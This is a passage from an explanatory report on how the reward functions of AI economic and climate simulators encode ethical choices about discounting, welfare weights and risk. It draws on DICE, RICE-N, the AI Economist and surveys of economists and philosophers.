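Drupp and colleagues sent a survey to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They asked each economist for a single long-run, global value for each part of the Ramsey rule and, separately, for a recommended discount rate. Of the 197 whose responses they used, 185 gave numbers.

| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
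| ρ | 1.10% | 0.50% | 1.47 | 0 to 8% |
| η | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth, g | 1.70% | 1.60% | 0.91 | −2 to 5% |
| Recommended rate | 2.27% | 2.00% | 1.62 | 0 to 10% |

The most common ρ was zero, and 38% of respondents gave 0.1% or less. But the long tail of higher answers led Drupp and colleagues to reject the IPCC's claim of a broad consensus on a ρ at or near zero. The economists agreed more about the overall discount rate. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%.

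Putting the mean ρ, η and growth forecast into the Ramsey rule gives 3.4%, more than a percentage point above the mean recommended discount rate. A few high answers pull the means up (the medians give 2.1%, close to the median recommendation), and most of the economists departed from the simple rule. Those who commented on uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower, and those who commented on environmental scarcity about one point lower. So a developer who enters the mean ρ (1.1%) and η (1.35) into a simulator has not adopted the discount rate that economists recommend on average.

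The recommendations also reflect the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern. Drupp and colleagues estimate that an economist who relied only on market returns would recommend a discount rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice towards future generations. Most of the economists wanted to consider both.

Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to 46 philosophers. Twenty-nine replied, 15 gave numbers, and only 11 recommended an overall rate. The mean recommended rate was also 2.27%, and the median was 2.4%. The philosophers' median ρ was lower than the economists' (0.075% against 0.5%) and their median η was higher (1.25 against 1), and the two differences nearly cancel. In an updated version of DICE, the social cost of carbon in 2020 was $219 a ton with the philosophers' medians and $227 with the economists'.

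The two groups also agree under another way of averaging, but on a much lower cost of carbon. No philosopher held the median pair of values. When Nesje and colleagues ran the model separately for each expert and took the median result, the cost fell to $112 for the philosophers and $130 for the economists. The $112 reflects the views of three philosophers, who rejected pure time preference entirely but set η at 2. At 2% growth, that gives a discount rate of 4%, not far from the rate in DICE-2016.

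A survey like this can show which values informed people defend. If an action scores highest at every rate from 1% to 3%, an auditor probably doesn't need to spend much time on the choice of rate. But a survey can't show that the average answer is right. Nesje and colleagues point out that economists have no special expertise in ethics. About half of the philosophers who replied gave no numbers, so the averages underrepresent people who distrust the framework.

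Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, argues that welfare functions should express the population's varied preferences, which can include views on which generations count. By that standard, experts are the wrong people to ask about discounting. Polling the public would help, but it would still leave out people not yet born, who have the most at stake.

### How two recent models chose a number

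Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add an AI industry to the 2023 version of DICE. Their model, DICE-AI, takes its ρ of 1.1% and η of 1.35 from the economists' survey. They describe this as the mean rate that economists recommend, but these are the mean parameters, and they produce a rate considerably higher than the mean recommended rate of 2.27%. Because r is calculated from ρ, η and growth rather than chosen directly, it differs between scenarios. It is about 3.9% in their moderate scenario, where growth settles at about 2.1%, and rises to about 6.6% in a scenario where AI works like a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100.

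Ye and colleagues give a source for each set of values and test three alternatives. The table shows the 2025 carbon price, per ton of CO₂, that maximises welfare.

| Source of ρ and η | Moderate AI growth | Industrial-revolution growth |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' means | $53 | $36 |
| Philosophers' means | $55 | $37 |
| Stern | $118 | $76 |
| DICE-2016 | $40 | $29 |

Replacing the DICE-2016 discounting values with Stern's roughly triples the price in the moderate scenario. The estimate of climate damage matters even more. One alternative damage function changed the $53 price to $29 and another changed it to $599, so an audit of discounting alone would miss the larger source of disagreement.

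Two details are worth checking in the code. DICE-2023 uses a discount rate that varies over time, and Ye and colleagues replaced it with a constant one to isolate the effect of AI, which is reasonable for their purpose but still changes how much the future counts. Their printed formula discounts by (1+ρ)^(−t) in a model that moves in five-year periods. Presumably t counts years. If it counted periods, the 1.1% rate would apply once every five years, or about 0.2% a year.

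*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, simulates how AI automation affects the economy. A planner divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment to maximise a household's discounted utility over an infinite future. The default discount rate is 5%, with an allowed range of 3% to 7%. The appendix cites one source that suggests 3.5% and another that reports 3% to 7% in developed countries, then uses "a round number of around 5%".

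Where GATE applies its 5% discount rate is a bigger problem than the choice of a round number. The appendix calls it a consumption discount rate, which would correspond to r and already include the wealth effect, ηg. But the model's objective applies it to utility, as ρ, so ηg is added to it. With GATE's default η of 1.45 and 2% growth, r becomes 7.9%. A million dollars of damage in a century is then worth about $370 today, compared with $6,700 if r were 5%. An r of 5% at that growth rate would require a ρ of 2.1%.

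The GATE paper presents its planner as a benchmark for how the economy might develop, and a high discount rate may be defensible as a description of impatient investors. Neither this paper nor the one by Ye and colleagues uses its model to train an AI. But a developer who turned either model into a training environment would inherit its discount rate, along with any confusion about what that rate measures.

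### The discount that training adds

The training discount factor γ applies once per step, so the yearly discount rate it implies depends on how long a step lasts. If a step lasts Δ years, the yearly rate is γ^(−1/Δ) − 1. A γ of 0.99 means about 1% a year with yearly steps, 4.1% with quarterly steps and 0.2% with five-year steps.

If the simulator's score already discounts by ρ, the two multiply, and wellbeing in year t gets a weight of

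$$\frac{\gamma^{t/\Delta}}{(1+\rho)^t}$$

The next table repeats the earlier calculation for $1 million of damage in 100 years, with 2% growth, but adds a training discount factor (γ) of 0.99.

| Source of ρ and η | Without γ | Five-year steps | Yearly steps | Quarterly steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | $12,000 | $10,000 | $4,500 | $220 |
| Economists' means | $22,000 | $18,000 | $8,200 | $400 |
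| Stern | $122,000 | $100,000 | $45,000 | $2,200 |

With quarterly steps, a system scored with Stern's values gives the damage less weight than DICE-2016 does on its own, although the system's documentation could still truthfully report a pure time preference of 0.1%.

These figures hold only if the reward is utility. If the reward is GDP or another sum of money, η is zero and γ may be the only discount. A γ of 0.99 with yearly steps then discounts money at 1%, which is below Stern's 2.1%. The same setting can therefore make a trained policy short-sighted or unusually patient, depending on whether the reward is utility or money.

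The simplest fix is to discount in one place. RICE-N, for instance, discounts only through γ. With five-year steps, a ρ of 1.5% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.928, and a ρ of 0.1% to about 0.995. A developer can instead keep ρ in the score and set γ to 1, if every run ends. Developers sometimes prefer a lower γ because it makes learning easier. They should then say so and also report how the trained policy scores without the extra discounting.

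Discounting works differently when the reward is the improvement in welfare at each step, as in Zheng and colleagues' work. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on welfare at the start and end of the run. With γ below 1, welfare after each intermediate step t also counts, with a weight of (1−γ)γ^(t−1). Lowering γ below 1 therefore changes which moments count, as well as how fast their weights shrink.

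### Where the simulation stops

A run that ends in year T gives no weight to anything after that year, unless the developer adds a terminal value. If wellbeing stayed constant forever, about e^(−ρT) of total discounted wellbeing would fall after year T. Biswas and colleagues' simulation covers 285 years, so about 1% of the total would fall after its end at a ρ of 1.5%, and about 75% at a ρ of 0.1%. A developer who chose the lower rate out of concern for future generations would therefore still leave out most of the total.

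Late effects can change the ranking of actions only if they differ between those actions, and many late effects of climate change do. In Ye and colleagues' moderate scenario with little effort to cut emissions, warming reaches 3.5°C this century and eventually peaks at 6.4°C. A simulation that stopped in 2100 would leave the later, hotter period out of the score.

Ending the simulation at a fixed date also distorts behaviour just before that date. In the last few steps, saving and cutting emissions lower consumption and bring almost no benefit before the run ends, so a trained policy that can detect the date can learn to stop doing both. Developers can reduce this distortion by running the simulation well past the period they care about and ignoring the final decades, or by adding a terminal value, which is a reward at the last step based on the state the policy leaves behind.

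### Preferences that no fixed γ can express

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) argues that some reasonable preferences don't fit any fixed discount factor γ.

In the example, a walker must follow a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that switch paths, and none of these utilities looks irrational. But the step-by-step rewards that reproduce the utilities of the high path and the mixed routes imply a utility of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. Pitis shows that the ranking is wrong for every fixed discount factor γ.

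Pitis then asks what rational preferences do require. Seven axioms, including the standard ones for expected utility and a rule that plans stay consistent before and after an action, lead to this form:

$$U(s,a)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')]$$

Here Γ replaces γ and can depend on the state and the action. It can sometimes exceed 1, as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

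If a climate simulator uses a fixed discount factor γ to represent extinction risk, the discount is the same whatever the AI does, so the AI isn't rewarded for making extinction less likely. A discount that depended on the AI's actions could reward this. So could modeling extinction as an event that ends the run, which is probably easier to build and audit.

Pitis also proves that a fixed-γ problem exists whose optimal values match the true utility of the best policy, which makes the result less of a problem for ordinary practice. The mismatch still affects suboptimal policies, which matter because training often ends with one and much of an auditor's work is comparing them.

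## Welfare weights: whose gains and losses count for how much

Discounting compares people who live at different times, but a score also has to compare people alive at the same time, because almost any tax or carbon price helps some of them and harms others. In the general welfare formula, this second comparison depends on curvature (η), which makes an extra dollar worth less to richer people, and the welfare weight (w), which multiplies each person's wellbeing. An auditor has to read the two terms together because one can cancel the other.

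### Four ways of adding people up

Suppose a simulated world contains two people, one consuming $50,000 a year and the other $5,000. A climate policy would cost the richer person $100 and save the poorer one $50.

The simplest score is total output, which adds up dollars regardless of who gets them. The policy loses $50 overall, so by this score it is worse than doing nothing.

An equal-weight utilitarian score adds up wellbeing, counting everyone's the same. The parameter η sets how quickly an extra dollar adds less to wellbeing as income rises. If a measure takes $2 from one person for every $1 it gives to someone with a tenth of the income, it breaks even at an η of about 0.3, where a dollar matters twice as much to the poorer person. With η = 1, the poorer person's dollar counts 10 times as much, so the measure clearly raises the total. With η = 1.45, the value in DICE-2016, it counts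 about 28 times as much.

A priority score also gives more weight to a gain in wellbeing when it goes to someone worse off, even if the gain is no bigger. One simple version weights each person's wellbeing by the inverse of their income. With η = 1, the poorer person's dollar then counts 100 times as much, because curvature and the weight each multiply its value by 10. The extreme version, called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the poorest person.

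Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, have the opposite effect. Each person's weight is the inverse of what an extra dollar adds to their wellbeing, or c^η. With η = 1, the richer person's wellbeing gets ten times the weight of the poorer person's. This exactly cancels the effect of curvature, so a dollar counts the same for both and the measure scores as a net loss.

| Score | Weight on the poorer person's wellbeing, relative to the richer's (η = 1) | Value of the poorer person's dollar, η = 1 | Value of the poorer person's dollar, η = 1.45 |
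|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | Not used | 1 | 1 |
| Equal-weight utilitarian | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Priority (inverse income) | 10 | 100 | 282 |
| Negishi | 1/10 | 1 | 1 |

With Negishi weights, the score doesn't penalize inequality, at least between people alive at the same time, though someone who finds η = 1.45 in the code might reasonably conclude that it does. An auditor can check for these weights by computing w·c^(−η) for every region in a given year. If the results are all equal, the score uses Negishi weights, even if its documentation calls them something else.

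Priority weights are harder to tell apart from high curvature. Equal weights with η = 2 also make the poorer person's dollar count 100 times as much, which is one reason weights are hard to infer from a system's decisions. If the priority weights apply only within each period, the two approaches imply different discount rates. At 2% growth, an η of 2 adds four percentage points to the discount rate, while an η of 1 with priority weights adds two.

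### The case for Negishi weights and the case against

A model that gives everyone equal weight and can move money between regions will transfer large sums from richer regions to poorer ones. In the two-person example, it would take $22,500 from the richer person and leave each with $27,500. Climate modellers considered transfers on that scale politically unrealistic and wanted a model that didn't recommend them.

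*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) traces Negishi weights to a 1960 theorem by Negishi, which shows that maximising a suitably weighted sum of everyone's utility gives the outcome that a competitive market would reach. In 1996, Nordhaus and Yang adapted the idea for RICE, recalculating the weights in every period so that a dollar has the same value in every region. Moving money between regions then doesn't increase the weighted total, and the optimal carbon price is the same everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in dollars. The climate models MERGE, REMIND and WITCH also use Negishi weights.

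The obvious objection is that these weights make the wellbeing of rich people count for more. Critics also call RICE inconsistent because it gives less value to a dollar that goes to richer future generations, but the same value to a dollar whether it goes to a rich or a poor region. A modeler doesn't have to assume diminishing returns to money, but it is odd to assume them only between generations.

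Recalculating the weights over time causes a more technical problem. Suppose one region's consumption per person grows at 4% a year and another's at 1%. Under the Ramsey rule with η = 1.5, their discount rates are ρ + 6% and ρ + 1.5%. RICE's weights replace both with a common rate based on an average across regions. Lang cites work by Dennig, Emmerling, Anthoff and others showing that this distorts the regions' time preferences and changes how much they save. The result is also inefficient in the economist's sense, meaning that someone could gain without anyone else losing. Negishi's original weights, which stay fixed over time, don't cause this problem.

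Nordhaus defends the maximisation as a way to simulate markets, and says it was never meant to describe what a world planner should do. If the existing distribution of wealth is unacceptable, he writes, the exercise is "purely algorithmic". This defence, like the one for market-based discount rates, justifies a forecast better than it justifies a reward. A developer who wants to keep Negishi weights in a reward needs either to give an ethical argument for them or to present the trained policy only as a prediction of market behaviour.

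Another defence separates efficiency from fairness, arguing that climate policy should maximise total income and governments should redistribute the gains by other means. Lang replies that governments may never make those transfers, and that if they did, the efficient amount of emissions cuts would generally change, because people's willingness to pay for a stable climate depends on their income.

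A model can rule out unrealistic transfers without unequal weights. Lang proposes choosing the weights on ethical grounds and imposing political limits separately, as constraints. In a training environment, this means leaving international transfers out of the allowed actions, as RICE already does by not letting its regions send each other money. Anyone reading the code can see that the action is missing, whereas using the weights to prevent transfers also changes how much every flood and crop failure counts in the model.

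### What the weights do to carbon prices

Lang ran a version of RICE with η = 1.5 and no transfers, and compared three ways of choosing carbon prices. The first uses Negishi weights. The second and third give everyone equal weight, but the second requires one price for the whole world, while the third lets prices differ by region.

| | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **Carbon price in 2025, per ton of CO₂** | | |
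| Negishi weights | $25 | $100 |
| Equal weights, one price | $29 | $121 |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US) | $23 (Africa), up to full decarbonisation in the five richest regions |
| **Peak warming** | | |
| Negishi weights | 3.00°C | 1.84°C |
| Equal weights, one price | 2.93°C | 1.73°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | 2.60°C | 1.59°C |

With a single world carbon price, switching from Negishi weights to equal weights raises the price by about 15% at the higher discount rate (ρ) and 21% at the lower one. These changes are modest compared with lowering ρ, which quadruples the price. The weights matter much more if prices can differ by region. Equal weights then cut total industrial emissions by 21% relative to Negishi weights (27% at the lower ρ), and rich regions bear far more of the cost.

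The gap between $5 and $338 arises because, with equal weights, the best plan sets carbon prices so that the last ton cut reduces wellbeing by the same amount in every region. A region where an extra dollar adds less to wellbeing therefore gets a proportionally higher price. In 2025, the US Negishi weight is about 70 times Africa's, and the US carbon price under equal weights is also about 70 times Africa's, because both ratios reflect the same difference in how much a dollar adds to wellbeing.

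Giving poor regions more weight doesn't always raise a uniform carbon price, because they have to pay it as well. Lang derives the condition for a world with a rich North and a poor South. The equal-weight price is higher than the Negishi price if and only if

$$\frac{D'_S}{D'_N}>\frac{C''_N}{C''_S}$$

where D′ is the damage that one more ton of emissions cuts would prevent in a region, and C″ is how steeply the cost of cutting rises there. A region with a flat cost curve makes more of the cuts when the price goes up, so it pays more of the bill. In one of Lang's illustrations, with η = 1.5 and cost curves that are equally steep relative to the size of each economy, the equal-weight price is 22% higher if the South's proportional damage is twice the North's. If it is half the North's, the price is 23% lower.

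The condition is equivalent to asking which region would choose the higher carbon price for the whole world. In RICE, at a ρ of 1.5%, Africa would choose $64 a ton in 2025, the US $30, China $13 and Russia $7. Under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights combine these preferences by "one dollar, one vote", and equal weights come close to "one person, one vote". For example, if two regions have equal populations, but one is ten times richer and prefers $30 while the other prefers $64, voting by dollars gives $33 and voting by people gives $47.

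Lang's finding that equal weights lead to a higher uniform world price depends heavily on the RICE model's damage estimate for Africa. When Lang removed Africa from the equal-weight sum, or gave it the same temperature damage function as the US, peak warming returned to 3.00°C, the same as with Negishi weights. RICE also treats everyone within a region as equally rich, which leaves out much of the world's inequality.

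### The AI Economist and its two objectives

The best-known AI system trained on a score of this kind sets taxes in a small computer game. In the version that Zheng and colleagues released in 2020, four simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade, and earn coins by building houses. Their skills differ, so one earns about 11 coins per house and another about 22. The AI planner sets tax rates at the start of each of the ten tax periods in a run, and the game divides the revenue equally among the workers at the end of each period. Workers may work less if taxes rise.

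The planner's main objective was equality multiplied by productivity, which is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0, where one worker owns everything, to 1, where all workers own the same amount. Compared with a free market with no taxes, the trained planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

Multiplying equality by output sets an exchange rate between them, in which doubling equality makes up for halving output. An equality of 0.4 with 100 coins scores 40, and so does an equality of 0.8 with 50 coins. The reported 47% rise in equality and 11% fall in output therefore raise the score by about 31%, since 1.47 × 0.89 is about 1.31. With the same rise in equality, output could have fallen by up to about 32% without lowering the score.

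People who care less about equality could still prefer the AI's taxes to the free market. If the score raised equality to a power a before multiplying it by productivity, the AI's taxes would score higher than the free market for any a above about 0.3. However, the planner trained with a = 1, and one trained with a lower value might have chosen a different tax schedule.

The product also has a less obvious property. Writing out the Gini index and ranking the N workers from poorest (k = 1) to richest (k = N) gives

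$$\text{equality}\times\text{productivity}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\,c_{(k)}$$

This score is a weighted sum of coins, with weights that depend only on rank. For four workers, from poorest to richest, the weights are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. The richest worker's coins add nothing to the score unless they are taxed and given to the others. If the four own 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the score is 66.7. It would be the same if each owned 16.7 coins, although three of the four would be poorer. With two people, the score is twice what the poorer one has, which is the Rawlsian rule.

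The product is calculated only from coins, so it also leaves out how hard anyone works. The workers' own utility falls with effort, but a planner trained on the product gets the same reward for extra coins no matter how much effort they took to earn.

The second objective does include effort. In the 2021 version, Zheng and colleagues trained planners either on the product or on a weighted average of the workers' utilities, which they call "utilitarian". The 2020 paper uses that word for equal weights, but in the 2021 paper each worker's weight is proportional to the inverse of their income, so an auditor shouldn't assume the label means equal weights. Because the simulation's η is only 0.23, a coin would count 1.7 times as much to someone ten times poorer under equal weights, compared with 17 times as much under the inverse-income weights, if those are held fixed.

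However, the weights change as workers' holdings change, so the score can fall when one worker gains and nobody loses. If one worker has 200 coins and another has 10, the weighted average of their utilities, leaving effort aside, is 9.64. If the richer worker gets another 100 coins, the average drops to 9.49. The richer worker's utility has gone up, but their weight has gone down, so the poorer worker's low utility counts for more in the average. With two workers, further gains to the richer one start to lower the average once they have about eleven times as much as the other. A planner trained on this score could earn reward by making a rich worker poorer with no benefit to anyone else, which is probably not what most people who favour priority for the poor want.

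Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with two existing tax systems, and which of the two did better depended on the objective. One was an adapted version of the 2018 US federal income tax. The other was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. The Saez taxes always beat the federal ones on the inverse-income objective, but the federal taxes often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

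The trained planner scored higher than the Saez formula on both objectives, which is less surprising because Zheng and colleagues trained it on each objective it was scored on. In 2020 it beat the formula by 16% on the product. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in goals, since the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities rather than the product. The 2021 comparison is fairer because the researchers tuned the formula's main parameter for each objective. In that comparison, with four workers, the planner led by over 12% on the product and over 8% on the inverse-income score.

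The planner learned similar tax schedules under the two objectives when there were four workers on an open map. With ten workers, the schedules diverged, and overall rates were lower under equality times productivity.

Designers of later tax planners built on language models face the same choice. TaxAgent (2025) is designed to balance equality and productivity, while LLM Economist (2025) is designed to increase social welfare, calculated from its simulated workers' utilities. The terms "balance" and "social welfare" don't specify the weights, so an auditor needs the formula.

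### Regions that are rewarded only for themselves

In RICE-N, the climate negotiation simulator by Zhang and colleagues, each agent maximises only its own region's reward, so the harm its emissions do elsewhere has a weight of zero.

Suppose a rich region could avoid a ton of emissions for $20, preventing $5 of damage to itself and $30 to a poor region. Maximising total output favours the cut, because $35 is more than $20. Negishi weights also favour it, despite their reputation, because they count the poor region's loss at its full dollar value. But the rich region's agent is rewarded only for its own region's consumption, so the cut lowers its reward by the equivalent of $15 and training discourages it. Raising the curvature parameter doesn't help poor regions here, because it only affects how the agent compares its own region's consumption at different times.

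Poorer regions therefore have to protect themselves by bargaining. In one protocol, each region proposes minimum emissions cuts for itself and a partner, and the partner accepts or refuses. Regions can also put tariffs on each other's goods. A small, poor economy may have little to offer or threaten, and if it refuses a bad deal it still has to live with everyone else's emissions. This could be a realistic picture of climate diplomacy, and Zhang and colleagues want to study how self-interested countries might cooperate. But the resulting agreements aren't necessarily fair just because every region consented to them.

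The competition built around RICE-N scores negotiation protocols partly on total world output, so a protocol that adds $2 billion to a rich region and takes $1 billion from a poor one improves the economic score. Entrants may design protocols that treat regions differently, for instance by requiring more of those with high past emissions, but fairness itself does not raise the score. One of the competition's tracks adds an expert jury that includes specialists in ethics, who could take fairness into account. Entrants can't make the agents more generous, because the rules require each agent to keep maximising its own region's reward so that any improvement comes from the protocol.

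### Language models that plan for GDP

Mi and colleagues' Economic World Model, a simulator, shows what a planner can do when its goal leaves out both distribution and effort. The researchers compared the tax and pension rules that a language model picked with and without the simulator's help. In one set of runs, they added an epidemic in 2020 that cut working hours and productivity.

When the goal was GDP, access to the simulator had these effects by 2025:

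| Task | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes, no epidemic | +13.3% | +8.9% |
| Taxes, with epidemic | +15.3% | +10.3% |
| Pensions, no epidemic | +3.1% | +2.1% |
| Pensions, with epidemic | +4.1% | +2.7% |

In the tax task, the planner made income taxes lower and less progressive, which raised take-home income from 2015. People worked more from 2016, and consumption rose in 2017. In the pension task, the planner chose later retirement and, from 2017, mostly lower contributions. People again worked more, but consumption rose only modestly.

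In every row, hours worked grew faster than GDP, so people produced less per hour than under the rival policy (about 4% less in the tax task). The simulated households' utility function subtracts a penalty for working, but the GDP goal leaves that penalty out. It also gives no weight to who received the extra income, which matters when the planner raises GDP partly by making taxes less progressive.

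When the goal was social welfare, the planner chose higher and more progressive taxes. Final-year welfare was 34.4% higher than without the simulator, hours were 12.4% lower and GDP was 11.1% lower. The welfare percentage is hard to interpret because adding a constant to everyone's utility would change it without changing which policy ranks first. The changes in hours and GDP don't have this problem, and both measures moved in the opposite direction under the GDP goal.

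## Risk: how uncertain and catastrophic outcomes are scored

A score would need a discount rate and welfare weights even if the outcome of every action were known. Because outcomes are uncertain, it also needs a way to compare safe outcomes with gambles and to weight a small chance of disaster. Few training set-ups have a parameter labelled "risk aversion". The treatment of risk usually depends on the shape of the reward formula, and sometimes on a line of code added to keep training stable.

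### Average reward and curved formulas

Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, regardless of how widely rewards vary from run to run. The trained policy can still be risk-averse about income or temperature if the formula that converts those outcomes into rewards is curved.

Suppose one action gives consumption of 100 for certain, and another gives an even chance of 60 or 150. The gamble averages 105, so it ranks higher when actions are scored on output. Under log utility (η = 1), it is worth the same as a sure 95, so the certain 100 ranks higher. The two actions tie at an η of about 0.5. With the AI Economist's η of 0.23, the gamble is worth about 103, so a planner would take it. With the 1.45 in DICE-2016, it is worth about 91.

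Penalties for missing a target are also curved. If the penalty is the squared inflation gap, a certain gap of 2 points lowers the reward by 4, while an even chance of a gap of 0 or 4 points lowers it by 8 on average.

All this depends on scoring each outcome first and averaging afterwards. If a simulator returns only its mean forecast, the gamble becomes a sure 105, and log utility ranks it above 100. Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy*, describe averaging over possible futures before applying the utility function as common practice in estimates of the social cost of carbon. This lets researchers keep η for discounting while staying neutral about risk. An auditor who finds log utility in the code therefore still has to check whether it is applied to each outcome or to their average.

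### What clipping does to risk

Developers often limit rewards to a fixed range because very large rewards can destabilise training. Dubey and colleagues' reward, for example, uses the tanh function, which flattens at both ends and is therefore concave for improvements in the simulator's loss and convex for deteriorations.

This example leaves out the formula's penalties and measures changes as a share of the loss at the start of the run. A guaranteed 40% reduction earns 0.380. An even chance of a 90% reduction or no change gives a larger average reduction, 45%, but earns only 0.358 on average, so training favours the guaranteed reduction. A guaranteed 40% increase earns −0.380, while an even chance of a 90% increase or no change earns −0.358 on average, so training favours the gamble even though its average outcome is worse. The trained policy would learn to be cautious about improvements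 on the baseline and to gamble when facing deteriorations, without anyone having chosen that as a value.

This matters most for disasters. The penalty is 0.96 for a loss that triples in one turn and 1.00 for one that grows a hundredfold. A 5% chance of the hundredfold loss, with no change otherwise, therefore carries an average penalty of 0.05, about half the penalty for a guaranteed 10% increase. The penalty also depends on how fast the loss grows. If the loss rises by three times its starting value, the total penalty is about 1.0 when the rise happens in a single turn but 2.3 when it is spread evenly over three turns.

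Cutting rewards off at a fixed minimum and maximum has similar effects near the limits. Dividing every reward by the same constant is the safer way to shrink large numbers because it doesn't change how gambles rank, but it may make ordinary improvements too small to learn from. An auditor can see what a reward formula does without running the simulator by feeding it a few pairs of gambles like these.

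### One parameter with three jobs

In the standard welfare formula, the parameter η governs attitudes to risk, inequality and time. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2023) points out that the usual utility function has the same curve whether it is used to compare two people, one person at two dates, or one person in two possible situations. The formula reflects only that consumption is higher in one case than in the other.

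| η | Sure value of an even chance of 60 or 150 | Value of a dollar to someone ten times poorer | Percentage points added to the discount rate at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 95 | 10 | 2 |
| 1.45 | 91 | 28 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 71 | 100,000 | 10 |

The last row is there because finance researchers commonly put investors' risk aversion between 5 and 10. Entering 5 into a climate simulator to make it cautious would also make it give almost no weight to the distant future. With 2% growth and no pure time preference, $1 million of damage in a century would be worth about $45 today.

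Raising η thus lowers the social cost of carbon through discounting and raises it through aversion to risk and inequality. In practice the discounting effect seems to be larger. *Meta-emulation* (2025) estimates that raising η by 1 lowers the median cost by $76 per ton of carbon, or about $21 per ton of CO₂. One likely reason is that many studies leave out aversion to risk and inequality. Averaging futures removes the effect of risk aversion, and Guerriero and colleagues find that fewer than 5% of studies published from 2020 to 2025 gave extra weight to losses in poorer regions.

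Whether one number, η, should represent attitudes to risk, inequality and time is an ethical question. Some economists argue for consistency, since a dollar should matter more to a person with less, whether that person is poor because of where they live, when they live or bad luck. Most people don't seem to think this way. *Siblings, not triplets* (Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2009) surveyed over 3,000 people and found that these three attitudes were only weakly correlated. This undermines the habit of measuring η from one kind of choice and using it for the others, though it doesn't refute the argument for consistency.

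### Separating risk from time

Epstein-Zin preferences, named after the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, give risk its own parameter. With α for risk aversion and β = 1/(1+ρ), the value of a plan from period t onwards is

$$V_t=\left[(1-\beta)\,c_t^{1-\eta}+\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}^{1-\alpha}\right]\right)^{\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\eta}}$$

The calculation first uses α to convert the uncertain future into an equally good certain one, so with α = 5 an even chance of 60 or 150 becomes 71. It then uses η to weigh that 71 against consumption today. *The Endogenous Grid Method for Epstein-Zin Preferences* (2026) notes that the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility when α equals η. That paper uses γ for risk aversion and ρ for the time parameter, which in a training environment could easily be mistaken for the training discount factor and pure time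 preference. Other papers report 1/η, the "elasticity of intertemporal substitution".

The separation has drawbacks. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) points out that these preferences are necessarily non-monotonic, meaning that they can favour a plan they rank as worse in every possible state of the world. They also don't fit standard reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards step by step and averages the totals, so a developer would have to change the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

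An alternative that does fit is to give a single reward at the end of each run, equal to a concave function of the run's total discounted welfare. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a climate model by Zhao and colleagues that transforms welfare in this way. The drawback is that the learner gets no feedback until the run is over.

α has no effect in a simulator with no randomness, such as DICE. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) cites work by Crost and Traeger showing that the separation changes the optimal carbon tax only when the model includes random risk, but that the change can then be large.

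Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen (2024), in *Discounting the Future*, calculated the social cost of carbon in a model where climate disasters strike at random and become more frequent as the planet warms. They compared disasters that destroy 1.6% of consumption on average with disasters twice as large and half as frequent. Converted to dollars per ton of CO₂, their results were:

| η (time only) | Risk aversion, α | Frequent, smaller disasters | Rarer, larger disasters |
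|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $48 | $48 |
| 1 | 5 | $52 | $57 |
| 0.67 | 0 | $99 | $99 |
| 0.67 | 5 | $98 | $107 |

Lowering η from 1 to 0.67 doubles the cost, while raising risk aversion from 0 to 5 changes it by −1% to +19%. Risk aversion has little effect at the lower η because it works in two partly offsetting ways. It makes disasters count for more, but it also makes the uncertain future as a whole seem less worth providing for, which raises the discount rate. Hogan and Wagner (2020) tried Epstein-Zin preferences in DICE and also found that the time parameter mattered more than risk aversion.

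The effect of risk aversion on the carbon cost also depends on the kind of risk. Cai reviews results from DSICE, a version of DICE with random shocks. When the risk is to long-run economic growth, more risk aversion raises the cost if η is high and lowers it if η is low. When the risk is a climate tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, more risk aversion always raises the cost. In one study, five interacting tipping points raised the initial cost nearly eightfold, far more than anything in the table. In these models the cost can also drop sharply after a tipping point has passed, because there is no longer anything to prevent. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a trained policy has malfunctioned if it relaxes its emissions cuts just after a catastrophe.

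### Fat tails

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, including the choice of discount rate. Nobody has data on extreme warming, so researchers who estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited evidence have to allow for the true spread being wider than their estimate. This turns a normal distribution into a "fat-tailed" one, in which probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

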